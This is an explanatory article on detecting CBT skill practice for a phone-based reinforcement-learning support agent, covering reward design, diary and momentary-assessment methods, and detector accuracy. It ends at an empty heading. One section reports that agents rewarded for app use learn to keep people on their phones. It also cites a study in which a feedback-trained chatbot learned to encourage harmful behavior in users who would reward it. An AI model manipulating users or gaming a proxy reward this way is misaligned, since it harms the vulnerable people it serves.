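# Detecting coping-skill practice in daily life while protecting privacy

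## Coping-skill practice and why an agent would measure it

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a psychological treatment, used most often for depression and anxiety, in which people learn to notice and change the habits of thought and behavior that keep them unwell. A course usually lasts between 5 and 15 sessions, according to the NHS. Sessions typically take an hour a week, so patients spend almost all of their time during treatment outside them. Therapists therefore assign homework to do between sessions. As *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth* explains, people have to practice new skills in the situations that give them trouble, or the skills will not carry over into daily life.

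Much of this homework draws on four techniques. Behavioral activation treats depression by having people plan and carry out rewarding or meaningful activities instead of withdrawing. Someone who has stopped seeing friends might arrange to meet one on Saturday, and go even if they feel low that morning. Relaxation can be as simple as five minutes of slow breathing before a difficult phone call. In exposure, people approach what they fear in graded steps, so a person afraid of dogs might first watch one from across the street and some weeks later pet a calm one. Cognitive restructuring means checking a distressing thought against the facts. For example, a man might think "I'm useless" when his manager walks past without a greeting. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT)* suggests asking what the evidence is for such a thought, or what you would tell a friend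 in the same position. Therapists often give patients a thought record, a form with space for the situation, the thought, the evidence for and against it, and a fairer alternative.

Homework appears to make therapy more effective. *Between-Session Homework in Clinical Training and Practice* summarizes meta-analyses in which therapy with homework outperformed therapy without it by about half a standard deviation (*d* = .53). The link between how much homework individual patients do and how well they fare is weaker, with a correlation of .26, or about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. The evidence in children is thin and inconclusive, according to *The Importance of Practicing at Home During and Following Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. In a survey of 100 therapists in *Expanding a Health Technology Solution to Address Therapist Challenges in Implementing Homework*, 94 asked clients to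 practice at least some of the time, and 69 thought it at least moderately important to know whether the client had done the task and how it went.

### Homework is not the same as using a skill

Suppose a therapist treating a woman for depression assigns her three things for the week: a planned walk with a friend, paced breathing when she feels tense, and a thought record. Between sessions, a software agent on her phone supports her with short messages and conversation. Each use of one of these skills in daily life, outside the app, is a practice event.

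She can complete her thought record homework without practicing the skill. She might fill in the whole form in a hurry the night before her session, without having questioned a single thought when it mattered. Hoet, Burgin and colleagues (2017) make this point about worksheets in *Reports of Therapy Skill Use and Their Efficacy in Daily Life*. She can also practice without recording it, for example by catching the thought "she only invited me out of pity" on the bus, weighing it for ten seconds and dropping it. A count of completed forms would include the hurried worksheet but miss the practice on the bus.

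*Skill Enactment and Knowledge Acquisition in Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Jackson, Calear and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms formal and informal skill enactment for this difference. It also separates how often people use skills from how many different skills they use and how well they use them. The paper reviews trials of CBT delivered by website, app or similar means. Of the 29 papers that measured skill use, 13 did so by counting activities that people completed inside the program, so they did not record informal enactment. The distinction may also explain some disappointing results. *Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes* reports a trial in people with diabetes and depressive symptoms that found no association between homework completion and improvement. One explanation the paper offers is that completion does not measure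 how well patients practice or whether they use the skills in their daily lives. Another is that nearly everyone did at least one assignment a week, which might already be enough to ease depressive symptoms.

### A diary study of skill use

Hoet and colleagues asked people about skills instead of homework. They analyzed data from 39 adults with depression, 85 percent of them women, with a mean age of 38. Twenty-two were in CBT and 17 were in self-system therapy, a related treatment that teaches people to set and pursue goals. An automated phone system called each participant on two random days a week throughout therapy, as a reminder to complete a survey at any time that day. The system recorded the date and time of every answer, so participants could not fill in all their entries at once in the waiting room, as they can with a paper diary.

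Participants used the phone's keypad to rate statements from one ("not at all") to seven ("very much"), including "Today I tried using some skills I've learned in therapy" and others about mood, energy, company, obligations and concentration. They also answered aloud an open question about which skills they had used. The analysis compared each person's days with their own average, so the results do not merely reflect cheerful people practicing more.

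On days with more skill use, people reported better mood, more enjoyment of company, more progress toward their goals and less avoidance of things they had to do. The differences were small. Each extra point on the seven-point skills question went with 0.12 points more positive mood and 0.09 points less negative mood on the same scale, so even a jump from "not at all" to "very much" would correspond to only about 0.7 points of positive mood. Skill use was not associated with some other measures, including how stressful the day's most stressful event was.

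The spoken answers are more directly useful for building a detector. In 180 of 634 recordings (28 percent), people said they had used no skills because they had only had a session or two, lacked motivation, or had not needed any that day, so a day without practice is not always a failure. Another 159 answers fitted none of the planned categories. They included "being with family", which could be behavioral activation or an ordinary family dinner.

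None of this shows that practice caused the better days. Participants rated their mood and their skill use in the same call, and people who feel well may find it easier to practice or may remember the day more favorably. Hoet and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could run in either direction. They add that answering questions about mood twice a week may itself help people, and that they had no comparison group without the diary. Their abstract nonetheless describes the results as further confirmation that skill use is a mechanism of action, which the design cannot support. Data that make the order of events clearer have not settled the question. *The relationship between posttherapeutic Cognitive Behavior Therapy skills usage and follow‐up outcomes* followed a large group of people at four points after online CBT. More frequent skill use was again associated with better outcomes, but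 the researchers did not consistently find that skill use at one point predicted improvement at a later one.

It is sensible for an agent to encourage practice, and the experiments on homework are the best support for doing so, but practice is still only a proxy for getting better.

### How an agent learns from a reward

A reinforcement learning agent needs a number, called the reward, that measures how things went. The agent gradually shifts toward actions that tend to produce more reward. A trial of CBT for chronic pain has already used such an agent.

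Suppose on Friday evenings the agent can either suggest that the woman text her friend about the walk or send nothing. Across many users, it has tried each option 100 times. People went for a walk 40 times after the suggestion and 25 times after no message. The agent will now send the suggestion more often, but it will still sometimes send nothing, in case the early results were luck or people have tired of the message. Many health apps use a simple version of this kind of learning called a contextual bandit, which also considers circumstances such as the time of day and tries to pick the option with the best immediate result. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes Thompson sampling, the most common variant in trials of this kind. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each option's reward, draws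 one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide range, so the algorithm still sometimes picks it.

All of this assumes that the agent has a record of the walks. Without one, the designer has to use some other measure, and the easiest to get are those the app already logs, such as openings, messages and minutes of use.

### What happens when the reward is app use

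If the agent were rewarded for minutes spent in the app, prompting the woman to fill in the thought record would earn a reward because she does it on screen, while the walk and the breathing would go unrecorded. A message that got her to put down her phone and go out would score worse than one that kept her typing on the sofa, so the agent would gradually favor messages that keep her on her phone, even though no one meant any harm.

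Gonzalez and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the agent decided whether to send a notification. The team wanted to reward low-salt choices, but no sensor could detect them. They judged that asking participants would be too burdensome, would leave many gaps and might not reflect what people really ate. So they rewarded the agent when the participant opened the app within 30 minutes. This was a reasonable proxy early in the trial, when people new to the diet would need to look things up. The team recognized that it would fail once people had learned to choose well, because they would no longer need the app and would look the same as people who had lost interest. Digital CBT has the same difficulty because, as Jackson and colleagues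 point out, some people improve and leave before they finish the program.

In LowSalt4Life 2 the damage was limited, because the agent could only send or withhold a notification, and its mistake would be to send too few. The team accepted that because people tire of notifications quickly. An agent that writes its own messages has far more ways to raise the number. It can ask one more question at the end of every conversation, or offer reassurance that brings the person back an hour later.

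Training chatbots for engagement does increase engagement. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this with its social chat characters, which are not therapy products. Seven of the eight models released beat the baseline in week-long comparisons, and the largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 percent in depth. Meta selected training examples partly by the predicted chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Training on user approval has its own risks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that, in simulated conversations about topics such as substance abuse, a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to encourage harmful behavior, but only in users who would reward it for doing so.

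Whether this makes real people dependent is less certain. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 adults living in the US who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued the help, and some also described a dependency that they recognized but did not act on. But all were regular users before the study began, many had no affordable alternative, and the study did not vary the reward to see what would change. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found too little evidence to show either true attachment to chatbots or a distinct behavioral addiction. The case against rewarding app use holds even without addiction, because the agent would learn nothing about two of the woman's three assignments.

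Makers of therapy chatbots have looked for better rewards, mostly inside the conversation. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a model on automated ratings of its CBT technique in sessions with simulated patients, and human experts' ratings of its skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from zero to one. Homework is one of the rated skills, but simulated patients can't do any between sessions, so the rating can only cover how the model talks about it. Nebius, the cloud company that hosted the training of the commercial therapy app Ash, outlines the app's reward in *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*. Comparisons by clinical experts carry the most weight, and the rest includes user ratings and whether people return to the app, but the outline doesn't list practice between conversations.

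### Three approaches and four yardsticks

To reward practice itself, a designer needs a record of it. Three approaches can be used alone or together. The simplest is ecological momentary assessment (EMA), which asks people short questions during daily life, usually on a phone, about the present moment or the last few hours. Passive sensing records behavior from phone or wearable sensors without asking the person to do anything. The third approach limits the data anyone else receives. Either the phone computes the result and keeps the raw data, or a server combines contributions from many people in a way that lets it recover only the totals.

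Any of these measurements can be judged on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the record matches what happened, and both false alarms and missed practice reduce it. Burden is the time and effort the measurement takes and how much it interrupts the person. Intrusiveness is how much it reveals about her life, and to whom. Reactivity is a change in behavior or reporting caused by the measurement.

They conflict even in one ordinary week. A question every evening could cover the walk, the breathing and the thought record, but it would interrupt her seven times. It might also lead her to do the breathing just so she can say yes, or to say yes without having done it. Location and step data would take no effort from her and might pick up the walk, but they would also reveal where she goes and would not show whether the friend came. Her phone could process those data itself and send only "walk: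 yes". That would reveal much less, but it would be wrong if she had walked alone to the pharmacy.

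## Defining a practice event and checking a detector against it

Before building a detector, the designer has to decide what counts as practice, including whether a walk alone to the pharmacy qualifies. They could count every attempt to use a skill, every completed exercise, every use at a moment that called for the skill, or only uses that meet some standard of quality. These definitions give different counts for the same week.

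Suppose that on Wednesday the woman texts her friend to arrange a walk, but the friend is busy. On Saturday she wakes up feeling low and wants to cancel, but goes anyway. She starts her breathing exercise four times. On Monday she does the full five minutes before a difficult phone call. On Tuesday she starts it after an upsetting email, but a colleague walks in after three breaths. On Wednesday and Thursday she does it at bedtime, when she is already calm, though on Wednesday she reads the news throughout. She weighs the thought about her friend's pity on the bus, and on Sunday night she rushes through the thought record form.

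| | Attempts | Completed exercises | Used when needed | Used well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with a friend | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paced breathing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking thoughts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Two definitions can give the same count but count different events. For checking thoughts, the one completed exercise is Sunday's form, but the one use that she needed and did well is the ten seconds she spent on it on the bus. Only Monday's breathing and Saturday's walk meet all four definitions.

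Counting attempts gives people credit for trying, but it treats three breaths the same as a five-minute exercise. Counting completed exercises works for breathing, which has a set length, but not for checking a thought silently.

Defining practice as skill use when needed comes closest to the purpose of treatment, but it requires a record of the need as well as the response. *Measuring Emotion Regulation Skill Use During Treatment* (Nauphal, Curreri and colleagues, 2021) shows one way to get this record from a 27-year-old man with borderline personality disorder who was learning to act against unhelpful emotional urges. He received reminders to report, at least once a day, his emotions, what had prompted them and how he had responded. The researchers classed each response as adaptive or maladaptive, then plotted the daily number of adaptive responses against the daily number of emotions.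 The two lines rarely met before treatment, but overlapped more during the four weeks of treatment and the four weeks after it. This method counts a day without strong emotions as neither a success nor a failure, which would be fair to the people in Hoet and colleagues' diary study who had not needed a skill that day.

The same rule works less well for her bedtime breathing and her walk. The breathing is rehearsal, which may be how she learns the skill well enough to use it before a phone call. The walk is part of behavioral activation, in which people are meant to follow the plan whatever their mood, so "when needed" can only mean "when planned".

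### Rating how well people practice

Ball, Flics and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of practice directly in *Quality of engagement with in-the-moment digital CBT during periods of distress*. While the 23 participants were in hospital for suicidal thoughts and behaviors, a therapist taught each of them three skills in three half-hour sessions: noticing emotions without judging them, replacing an unhelpful emotional behavior with a better one, and finding other interpretations of an automatic thought. For 28 days after discharge, they received six surveys a day on their phones, three of which offered a short written exercise in a skill of their choice. They completed 945 exercises in total, ranging from 1 to 170 per person.

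Coders scored two key parts of each exercise from 0 to 2 for how complete and relevant the answers were, then averaged the two scores. When the exercise asked for an unhelpful behavior, "Be happy" earned 0, "Feel depressed" earned 1 because it is a relevant experience but not a behavior, and a specific behavior such as drinking earned 2. Pairs of coders agreed on only 67 percent of a first batch of 260 exercises, but on 83 percent of a later batch of 300. After correction for chance, agreement rose from moderate (kappa of 0.43) to fairly strong (kappa of 0.67).

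Sixty percent of the exercises received the top score. Differences between people accounted for only 29 percent of the variation in quality. The rest came from differences among exercises by the same person and from coding noise. Quality was slightly lower when a participant's suicidal intent or urge was above its usual level. Each extra point of intent on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with quality 0.06 points lower. A count of exercises doesn't capture these differences because it gives a careful exercise and a nearly empty one the same weight.

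Across the three skills combined, practice quality was not associated with changes in mood or suicidal thoughts immediately after the exercise. For individual skills, better practice at replacing behaviors was associated with larger drops in suicidal intent and anger, and better practice at reinterpreting thoughts was associated with larger drops in anger. These three associations came from 36 comparisons in a small sample, so they need replication.

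These were also typed exercises inside an app, and Ball and colleagues point out that an answer with little detail does not necessarily mean poor practice. Someone can think hard and type only three words. A rule that counted only high-quality practice would therefore discard some good practice. It would discard more when people are most suicidal, when even a clumsy attempt may be worth encouraging.

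Some diaries combine skill use and its benefit on one scale. In *Suicidal Ideation and Skill Use During In-patient Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, patients chose each day from eight options, ranging from not having thought about skills to using them automatically with benefit. The options in between included thinking about skills without using them, trying and failing, and using them without benefit. The distinctions between thinking, trying and using are worth copying, but benefit should not count, at least for a reward, because a person who breathes exactly as taught before a phone call that goes badly has still practiced.

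A workable compromise is to count real attempts outside the app, label each with its skill, and ask about need and quality only on a sample of occasions. Each skill needs a written rule for what counts as a real attempt. The walk might count if she leaves home and does the planned activity or a reasonable substitute, so a text message would not be enough. Breathing might have to last at least one minute. Checking a thought might require identifying a specific thought and at least one piece of evidence or one alternative. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the designer should fix them before looking at any detector's results.

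### What to check the detector against

The next requirement is a reference standard, the best available record of what happened. Existing research offers few good ones. Jackson and colleagues found that only 29 of 456 eligible papers on digital CBT (6.4 percent) measured skill use. Mindfulness research has measured home practice more often, but all 14 studies in *The Utility of Home-Practice in Mindfulness-Based Group Interventions* relied on self-report, and none reported how reliable or valid its measure was.

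Diaries are cheap and can cover all three of the woman's skills, including the one she practices entirely in her head. Their weaknesses, according to *Smartphone Monitoring of Participants' Engagement With Home Practice During Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction*, include memory lapses, answers that make people look good, and lost paper. *The effects of amount of home meditation practice* counted missing entries as no practice, although some could have meant that people practiced and didn't report it. The results were almost identical when the analysis included only people with some data in all seven homework records. Someone checking a detector should instead leave out periods with missing entries, because otherwise a correct detection on a day with no diary entry would look like a false alarm.

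Recorders do not depend on memory. Martin, Collins and colleagues (1981), in *Assessing compliance to home relaxation*, introduced an early method that still relied on the patient. They put a one-second tone on a relaxation tape, and patients noted after each session whether they had heard it. Patients therefore knew someone was checking, and had to listen for the tone while trying to relax.

Hoelscher, Lichstein and Rosenthal removed both difficulties in 1984. Hotz's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Self-Efficacy in Adherence to Relaxation Practice*, describes their study. The 21 participants had generalized anxiety disorder, which involves persistent and excessive worry. They met weekly in small groups for four weeks to learn progressive muscle relaxation, in which people tense and release one group of muscles after another. Between meetings they were to practice once a day with a tape. The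 researchers sealed the tape inside a tape recorder and hid a stopwatch in the battery compartment. The stopwatch ran whenever the play button was down, recording the total playing time.

Hotz writes that participants reported 126 percent more practice than was recorded. The recorders showed that the group did 71 percent of the assigned practice and that only a quarter of participants kept to the schedule. Participants also rated their confidence that they could practice. These ratings correlated at .65 with reported practice but only .37 with stopwatch-recorded practice, so the reports may partly have reflected how people saw themselves. Anxiety fell during treatment, but it did not fall further in people with more recorded practice.

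Other studies from the same years also found overreporting. Hotz puts it at 135 percent for 12 anxious patients and 107 percent for 12 patients with high blood pressure in one 1986 study, and at 91 percent for 50 patients with high blood pressure in another. In 1983, Taylor and colleagues used a concealed circuit to record practice by 23 patients who were supposed to practice at least five times a week. Their diaries showed that 71 percent did so, compared with 39 percent according to the recordings.

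Some of the percentages are hard to reconcile with the practice rates beside them. If people did 71 percent of one session a day and reported 126 percent more, they claimed about 1.6 sessions a day, far more than they were asked to do. The 12 patients with high blood pressure averaged 7.4 recorded sessions a week, so an overstatement of 107 percent would mean they reported about 15. Some of these figures may instead be ratios of reported to recorded practice. If the 1984 reports equaled 126 percent of recorded practice, the exaggeration was about a quarter. Either way, people reported more practice than they did, but the early studies don't reliably show how much more.

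Digital recorders have since given smaller figures. In a meditation study of 20 people, *Objective and subjective adherence in mindfulness meditation trials* (Wahbeh and Oken, 2012), participants reported 86 percent of the possible minutes, while the app that played the exercises logged 76 percent, an overstatement of about 13 percent. The gap was larger in *Mindfulness-based stress reduction for community-dwelling older adults with subjective cognitive decline*, where diaries averaged 131.6 minutes a week and tablets 96.4. The paper reports this as 27 percent inflation, using the diary figure as the base, but the gap is 37 percent of the recorded time. *Online yoga in myeloproliferative neoplasm patients* reports almost the same proportion, with about 56 minutes a week by self-report and 41 by web tracking.

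Exaggeration doesn't explain all of that gap. The yoga researchers suggest that people may have counted setting up, clearing away or resting for longer at the end. Recorders also make errors because, as Hotz notes, they measure use of the device rather than practice. A tape can play in an empty room, and a person who knows the exercise by heart can practice without it. A log of the woman's breathing audio would miss every time she practiced without the audio, which she is likely to do more often as she improves.

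Other people can supply a record too, although each sees only part of her week. Her friend could confirm the walk but not the thought on the bus, and having someone watch for practice would be intrusive and might change what she does. Therapists can judge whether she has understood a skill, but they mostly hear about practice from her, and Hotz reports that clinicians' ratings of adherence are unreliable when compared with more direct measures. Therapists who do rate practice should score amount and quality separately, as in *Does remote match reality?*, a study of panic disorder treatment that scored each from 0 to 3. The *Homework Compliance Form*, by contrast, gives the same score to an hour of homework on two days and to 15 minutes of a one-hour tape every day, so even a detector that recorded both patterns correctly could not match them to that one score.

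Skill questionnaires are the weakest choice for this purpose. Nauphal and colleagues explain that these questionnaires mostly capture general tendencies over long periods, are prone to recall errors, and agree poorly with reports that people give at the time. Tasks that ask people how they would handle an imagined situation measure whether they know a skill, not whether they use it in daily life.

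The best reference standard therefore differs by skill. For the walk, a designer could combine the plan, a same-day report and, with everyone's agreement, the friend's confirmation. For breathing, the audio log can confirm some sessions, but those without audio need a report. For checking thoughts, the only evidence is her own account, which a coder can judge if it briefly describes the thought and the alternative. Where two records disagree, it is better to mark the period as uncertain than to choose the record that agrees with the detector.

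### How accurate are answers given in the moment?

Much depends on self-report, and questions asked during the day, a method called ecological momentary assessment (EMA), sometimes produce accurate answers. Stinson, Liu and Dallery (2022), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment*, reviewed 32 studies that compared EMA on mobile devices with more objective measures, such as biochemical tests and motion sensors. Agreement ranged from 1.8 to 100 percent and varied between individuals, behaviors and studies. Stinson and colleagues could not identify any feature that the most accurate studies shared. They conclude that EMA can be accurate, but a designer cannot assume that a new question will produce accurate answers.

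Asking people in the moment seems to produce more accurate reports than asking them later, at least for exercise. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Physical Activity* compared a week of daily phone reports with motion sensor data in 238 adults. For moderate to vigorous activity, the phone reports had a correlation of .31 with the sensor data, compared with .17 and .20 for two standard questionnaires. All three correlations are low, and exercise is easier to check than a mental skill such as weighing a thought, which no comparable instrument can detect. Careless answers, discussed in the next section, also add error.

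Errors in the reference standard make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a detector finds all 100 of a group's real practice events and nothing else, while the diaries contain those 100 plus 37 that never happened, the same proportion as in the yoga and older adults' studies. The detector would seem to miss 27 percent of practice when checked against the diaries. A detector can also look better than it is when it shares a mistake with the diary. If both count any walk as the planned one, they will wrongly agree that a walk to the pharmacy was practice.

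### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

With a definition and a reference standard, the designer can divide each person's waking time into periods and compare the two records. Sensitivity is the share of real practice events that the detector finds. Specificity is the share of periods without practice that it correctly leaves unmarked. Positive predictive value is the share of its detections that are correct. An agent that receives only detections depends heavily on positive predictive value, which can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high.

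A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 checks 1,000 two-hour periods, which is about four months for one person who is awake 16 hours a day. Practice occurs in 10 percent of the periods, at most once in each.

| | Practice occurred | No practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marks practice | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Detector marks nothing | 20 | 810 | 830 |
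| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector is right in 80 of its 170 detections, or 47 percent. It makes relatively few mistakes in periods without practice, but there are nine times as many of those, so the false alarms outnumber the real finds. It also reports 170 events when there were 100. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

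where *p* is the share of periods that contain practice.

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. This detector is right in 890 of the 1,000 periods, or 89 percent, and a detector that never marked anything would be right in 90 percent. Improving specificity would raise the positive predictive value more than improving sensitivity. By the formula, raising sensitivity to 1.00 would lift the value only to 53 percent, while raising specificity to 0.98 would lift it to 82 percent.

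Detections of rarely practiced skills are even less reliable. The woman takes her walk once a week, so it occurs in one of 56 two-hour periods, or about 2 percent. With the original sensitivity and specificity, only about 14 percent of detected walks would be real. The designer should report results for each skill separately, because good results for breathing could hide useless ones for walks.

The length of the period also matters. If a user finishes a breathing exercise at 3:55 but logs it as 4:05, a strict comparison that starts a new period at 4:00 counts one correct detection as both a miss and a false alarm. A tolerance of, say, 30 minutes either way avoids this, but the designer has to choose it in advance because a large enough tolerance will make any detector look good.

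### Agreement within each person and between people

In Wahbeh and Oken's meditation study, reported and recorded practice had a correlation of .82 across people. Those who practiced more tended to report more, but the correlation does not show whether anyone's reports were right about a particular day. If a user practices on Monday and Wednesday and the detector marks Tuesday and Thursday, her weekly total is correct even though every detection is wrong. An agent could not learn from those detections whether Monday's message worked.

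Conversely, a detector might follow each person's good and bad weeks closely but still count every dog owner's morning walk as behavioral activation. Because the error is the same every day, it wouldn't show up in comparisons within one owner's data, but an agent that learned from many users could overestimate how well its messages work for dog owners.

Both kinds of agreement need checking, which requires suitable data. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment Is a Feasible and Valid Methodological Tool*, Maher, Rebar and Dunton (2018) collected such data by prompting 104 older adults six times a day for ten days while they wore an activity monitor. They then compared each answer with the monitor's reading at that prompt. With data like these, a designer can calculate sensitivity and specificity for each person and report the spread across people as well as the average. For daily counts, the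 designer can subtract each person's own average from each record. The remaining day-to-day variation in the two records should match.

Figures for one person are imprecise. If the detector finds 8 of someone's 10 practice events, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44 to 97 percent. Multilevel models can help by estimating individual differences while drawing on data from the whole group. *Validation of Ecological Momentary Assessment With Reference to Accelerometer Data* (Noh, Im and colleagues, 2025) used such models for repeated reports of physical activity.

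Checks also have to continue after the first weeks. In Taylor and colleagues' study, patients went from 6.1 relaxation sessions in week one to 2.5 in week eight. With 56 two-hour periods a week and the detector from the worked example, the share of detections that are correct would fall from 49 to 27 percent over those weeks, even with no change to the detector.

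## Asking the person: prompts, missing answers and burden

A designer who relies on the woman's own reports has to decide when to ask, how far back each question goes and how to word it. Every question also takes some of her time, and people who tire of questions skip them or answer without thinking.

### When to ask

Prompts can come at fixed times, at random times or once at the end of the day, or the person can report each time she practices. Fixed times suit behavior that happens at the same hour every day, according to Courtney and Dunton (2026), in *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research*, but fixed times also let people prepare. If she knows a question about her breathing exercise comes at six, she may do the exercise just before six so that she has something to report.

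Random prompts make this harder, and they suit skills that she uses at unpredictable moments. Because purely random prompts can bunch together, researchers often split the day into blocks and pick a random moment in each. *Affect in response to stressors and coping strategies*, an older study of people with borderline personality disorder, used six two-hour blocks within a 12-hour window that each participant chose. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* (Henry, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of schedule in 52 percent of 130 studies of young people, and fixed times in 26 percent.

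A random prompt can also interrupt the conversation that makes the walk worthwhile. Event-triggered reports avoid this because she taps a button only after finishing her breathing exercise, which also records the exact time. But if she doesn't tap it all afternoon, the designer can't tell whether she didn't practice or forgot to report it.

A daily prompt can turn into an event-triggered report if people answer it only on days when they practice. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Document and Investigate Caregiver Practices*, James, Shotwell and colleagues (2026) asked five caregivers of children with disabilities to log the therapy exercises they did at home once a day for 30 days. The caregivers completed 82 of 150 entries, all of which reported practice. They said that a blank day generally meant no practice, so the researchers counted blanks as zero. However, two caregivers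 logged much less after major family events, and some of their blanks may have had other causes.

A single evening question works well for the walk, which she will remember, but less well for ten seconds of thinking at lunchtime. A reasonable compromise is to ask every evening and add two or three random daytime prompts in occasional weeks. Courtney and Dunton call such clusters of frequent questions measurement bursts. The bursts show what happens within a day without making her answer that often all year.

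### How far back a question reaches

Questions about the present moment leave little room for memory errors, but they miss nearly all practice. In a 16-hour waking day, one random prompt has a 1 in 192 chance of arriving during a five-minute breathing exercise, and six prompts raise that chance to only about 3 percent. The question therefore has to cover a period of time.

How long a period a prompt can ask about depends on what she has to remember. Courtney and Dunton advise short windows for feelings but accept several hours for concrete events, such as having spent time with one's child. In the simulated study reported in *Support for the coverage EMA*, people could describe separate sounds they had heard over two hours. People may well forget a passing thought sooner than a sound.

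A week is too long a recall period, especially for people with depression. *Ecological Momentary Assessment versus Weekly Questionnaire Assessment of Change in Depression* explains that people tend to overestimate their past feelings, both good and bad, and that depression further distorts memory for emotional experiences.

Recall of practice can also be inaccurate. Before the daily logs began, caregivers in James and colleagues' study recalled an average of 71 minutes of practice a day over the previous week, but their logs averaged 23. The comparison is rough because it covers different weeks and only five people. One caregiver's recalled figures multiply out to 286 minutes a day, which accounts for most of the gap, while another recalled about 6 minutes a day and later logged about 21. The 23-minute average also appears to exclude the 68 of 150 days left blank. Counting those days as zero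 would lower it to about 13.

The time windows that prompts ask about should not overlap either. If prompts at 11:50 and 12:40 both ask about the past two hours, a breathing exercise at 11:30 is counted twice. Asking about the time "since the last question" avoids this, but a person who has missed a prompt must guess which question was the last. A clock time is clearer, and the phone can fill in the time of the person's last answer.

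### Wording and answer formats

Asking "Did you manage to practice your breathing today?" implies that "yes" is a success, as does showing a row of stars after every "yes". A neutral question describes the behavior in the words the person's therapist used, makes it easy to say no, and allows for days when the person didn't need the skill. Even neutral questions may cause some reactivity, meaning that being asked changes the behavior being measured.

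A yes/no question is the quickest to answer, but a "yes" to "Did you use a skill?" doesn't show which skill the person used. A checklist does, and it reminds her of skills she might have forgotten, though she may tick one because it sounds familiar. Free text can capture practice that isn't on a checklist, but it takes longer and is often ambiguous, as with the "being with family" answers in Hoet and colleagues' diary study. Of the 126 studies in Henry and colleagues' review that described their answer formats, 39 used yes/no questions, 23 used checklists that allowed several answers, and 15 used free text.

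For the three assigned skills, short lists of answers can separate practice from near misses:

| Skill | When to ask | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with a friend | Evening of the planned day | "You planned a walk with your friend today. What happened?" | We went; I walked alone; I did something else instead; The plan fell through; I decided not to go; Not sure |
| Paced breathing | Afternoon or evening | "Between noon and now, did you do any paced breathing?" | No; Yes, for less than a minute; Yes, for a minute or more; Not sure |
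| Checking thoughts | Afternoon or evening | "Between noon and now, did a thought bother you? If so, what did you do?" | No thought bothered me; One did, and I let it be; One did, and I looked for evidence or another explanation; Not sure |

The third question records the need for the skill as well as its use. On a small sample of occasions, the app could then ask, "What was the thought, and what did you weigh against it?" A coder could use her answer to check whether her "yes" fits the written definition.

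If "yes" leads to three more screens of questions and "no" ends the survey, people will soon learn that "no" is quicker. James and colleagues followed a "yes" by asking what had helped and a "no" by asking what had got in the way, so neither answer let people finish at once.

### How often people answer

In research studies, people answer roughly three-quarters of prompts. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent synthesis for young people, pools 285 samples with 17,441 participants. On average, 67 percent of those invited agreed to take part, participants answered 72 percent of prompts, and 97 percent stayed to the end. The average is a poor guide to a new study's response rate, however, which would probably fall somewhere between 41 and 100 percent.

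Few features of the studies explained these differences. Response rates fell by 0.8 percentage points per year of publication, but the year accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between samples. However, doubling the number of questions from 20 to 40 predicted a drop in the share of people who agreed to take part, from 61 to 53 percent. Doubling the length of a study from 14 to 28 days predicted a smaller drop in the share who stayed, from 96 to 94 percent.

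Adults in treatment respond at similar rates. Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, found a mean response rate of 74.5 percent across 38 studies of adults with diagnosed mental disorders. Rates were lower in studies with more prompts a day, but not in those with more questions per prompt, which favors fewer, slightly longer surveys. In *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, response rates were also lower with more prompts, averaging 91 percent for once-a-day diaries and 77 percent for several prompts a day. Some of those studies had dropped participants who answered too rarely, which raises the averages.

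Cook, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness*, found lower response rates in studies that asked more questions. They combined nine studies with 454 participants, most of them older adults, who answered on smartwatches or tablets. The overall response rate was 80 percent, and each extra question was associated with a rate about 1.9 percentage points lower. The studies also differed in age group, location and length, so the number of questions may not fully explain the difference.

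The same study recorded what people were doing before each prompt. They answered somewhat more often when they had been at home (a correlation of .17) or were near a change of activity (.12). These correlations are weak, but an algorithm that chooses when to ask could use them. Participants aged 50 or older answered 85 percent of evening prompts and 81 percent of earlier ones, while younger adults answered about 65 percent at any time of day.

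None of these figures comes from an app used for a year. The average protocol in Henry and colleagues' review ran for two weeks, with six prompts a day that took about three and a half minutes each. That is about 21 minutes a day, which few people would put up with for long. Tapping three answers in the evening might take the woman 20 seconds.

### Paying for answers

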